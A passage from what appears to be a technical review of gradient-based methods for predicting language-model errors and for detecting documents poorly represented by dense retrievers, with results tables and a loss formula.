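| Semantic entropy | 74 | 81 |
| Classifier on last-layer activations | 69 | 77 |
| Grad Detect | 81 | 86 |

Grad Detect did better than the other methods on every model. But it was trained on labelled answers, while the probability and entropy scores were not. The activation classifier was also trained on labels, but it used only one layer and did worse than the highest token probability on all eleven models. A fairer baseline would use the activations of all layers.

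Because the gradient does not depend on the model's answer, Grad Detect predicts which questions the model will get wrong, not whether a particular answer is wrong. It may do this partly by recognising difficult topics. Training a classifier on the text of the questions alone would show how much of Grad Detect's performance comes from recognising topics.

The useful signal is spread across the network, although the paper's abstract claims that the last five layers contain over 97% of it. The detector kept 98% to 99% of its accuracy with only the last five layers, but it also kept 96% to 97% with only the first five.

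The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes a hallucination detector that was trained on gradients and changes in embeddings before Kamat and colleagues trained theirs.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model and benchmark. For Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, Grünefeld and colleagues measured an AUROC of 56% for semantic entropy, while Liew and colleagues measured 71%. Grünefeld and colleagues used a compressed version of the model and a language model as judge, while Liew and colleagues judged answers by their similarity to a reference. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) criticise comparing results that rest on different definitions of correctness. They also point out that uncertainty has no ground truth, so most researchers test uncertainty scores against correctness.

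### Documents that a search model represents poorly

*When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?* (Ko, Kim et al., 2025) uses gradients to find documents that are unfamiliar to a dense retriever. A dense retriever is a language model that turns documents and search queries into embeddings and returns the documents closest to a query. If it represents a new document poorly, searches may miss that document. Ko and colleagues want to detect such documents before anyone searches for them.

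Their method, GradNormIR, creates its own labels. It uses each document d as a query, after randomly switching off 2% of its representation. The eight nearest documents count as relevant. For each relevant document $d^+$, the method picks four similar documents $d_j^-$ that are not among d's nearest neighbours and counts them as irrelevant. The loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(d,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(d,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(d,d_j^-)/\tau}}$$

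where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings and τ is a temperature. With τ = 0.05, a relevant document at a similarity of 0.80 and four irrelevant ones at 0.60 give a loss of 0.07. If the irrelevant ones are at 0.78, the loss rises to 1.30.

The score is the gradient norm of this loss, averaged over the eight relevant documents. Unlike in GradNorm, a large value indicates an unfamiliar document. Ko and colleagues set the threshold using 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, which the retrievers had seen in training. They describe the threshold as the median score of these documents in one place and as the average in another.

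They tested four retrievers on ten datasets from BEIR, a search benchmark that covers many subjects. For each group of documents, they measured how often a document appeared in the first 100 results for a relevant query. A lower rate for flagged documents means better detection. The table gives the average percentage over the ten datasets.

| Retriever | All documents | Flagged by best other method | Flagged by GradNormIR |
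|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 73.48 | 70.31 | 65.03 |
| Contriever | 66.06 | 63.87 | 61.46 |
| E5 | 70.00 | 68.33 | 65.59 |
| GTE | 73.55 | 71.74 | 68.62 |

GradNormIR did best with every retriever, but the retrievers still found most of the documents it flagged when given relevant queries. The results also varied between datasets. With BGE, the retrieval rate fell from 59.67% to 31.49% on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, but barely changed on Quora, where BGE found nearly every document anyway.

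The score may be more useful for judging a whole collection. For each dataset, Ko and colleagues chose the retriever with the smallest share of flagged documents. This method picked the best of the four retrievers in five of the ten datasets and never did worse than the three other selection methods.

They also gave Contriever the ten datasets one after another and retrained it only when GradNormIR flagged more than half of the new documents. This led to six rounds of retraining, and from the sixth dataset on, the average search results were better than with retraining on every dataset. They tested only one order of the datasets, so another order might give a different result.

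### Corrupted text

None of these experiments measured how well gradient scores detect corrupted text, such as prompts with typing errors, missing words or scanning faults. Ko and colleagues tested changes of subject, and Liew and colleagues added noise to find fragile answers, not to detect the noise. The results for corrupted images may not carry over to text, because a typing error can split a word into different tokens, while image noise usually changes each pixel only slightly. A test could follow GraN, which detects wrong predictions on noisy images, by treating misspelt questions as normal if the model still answers them correctly.
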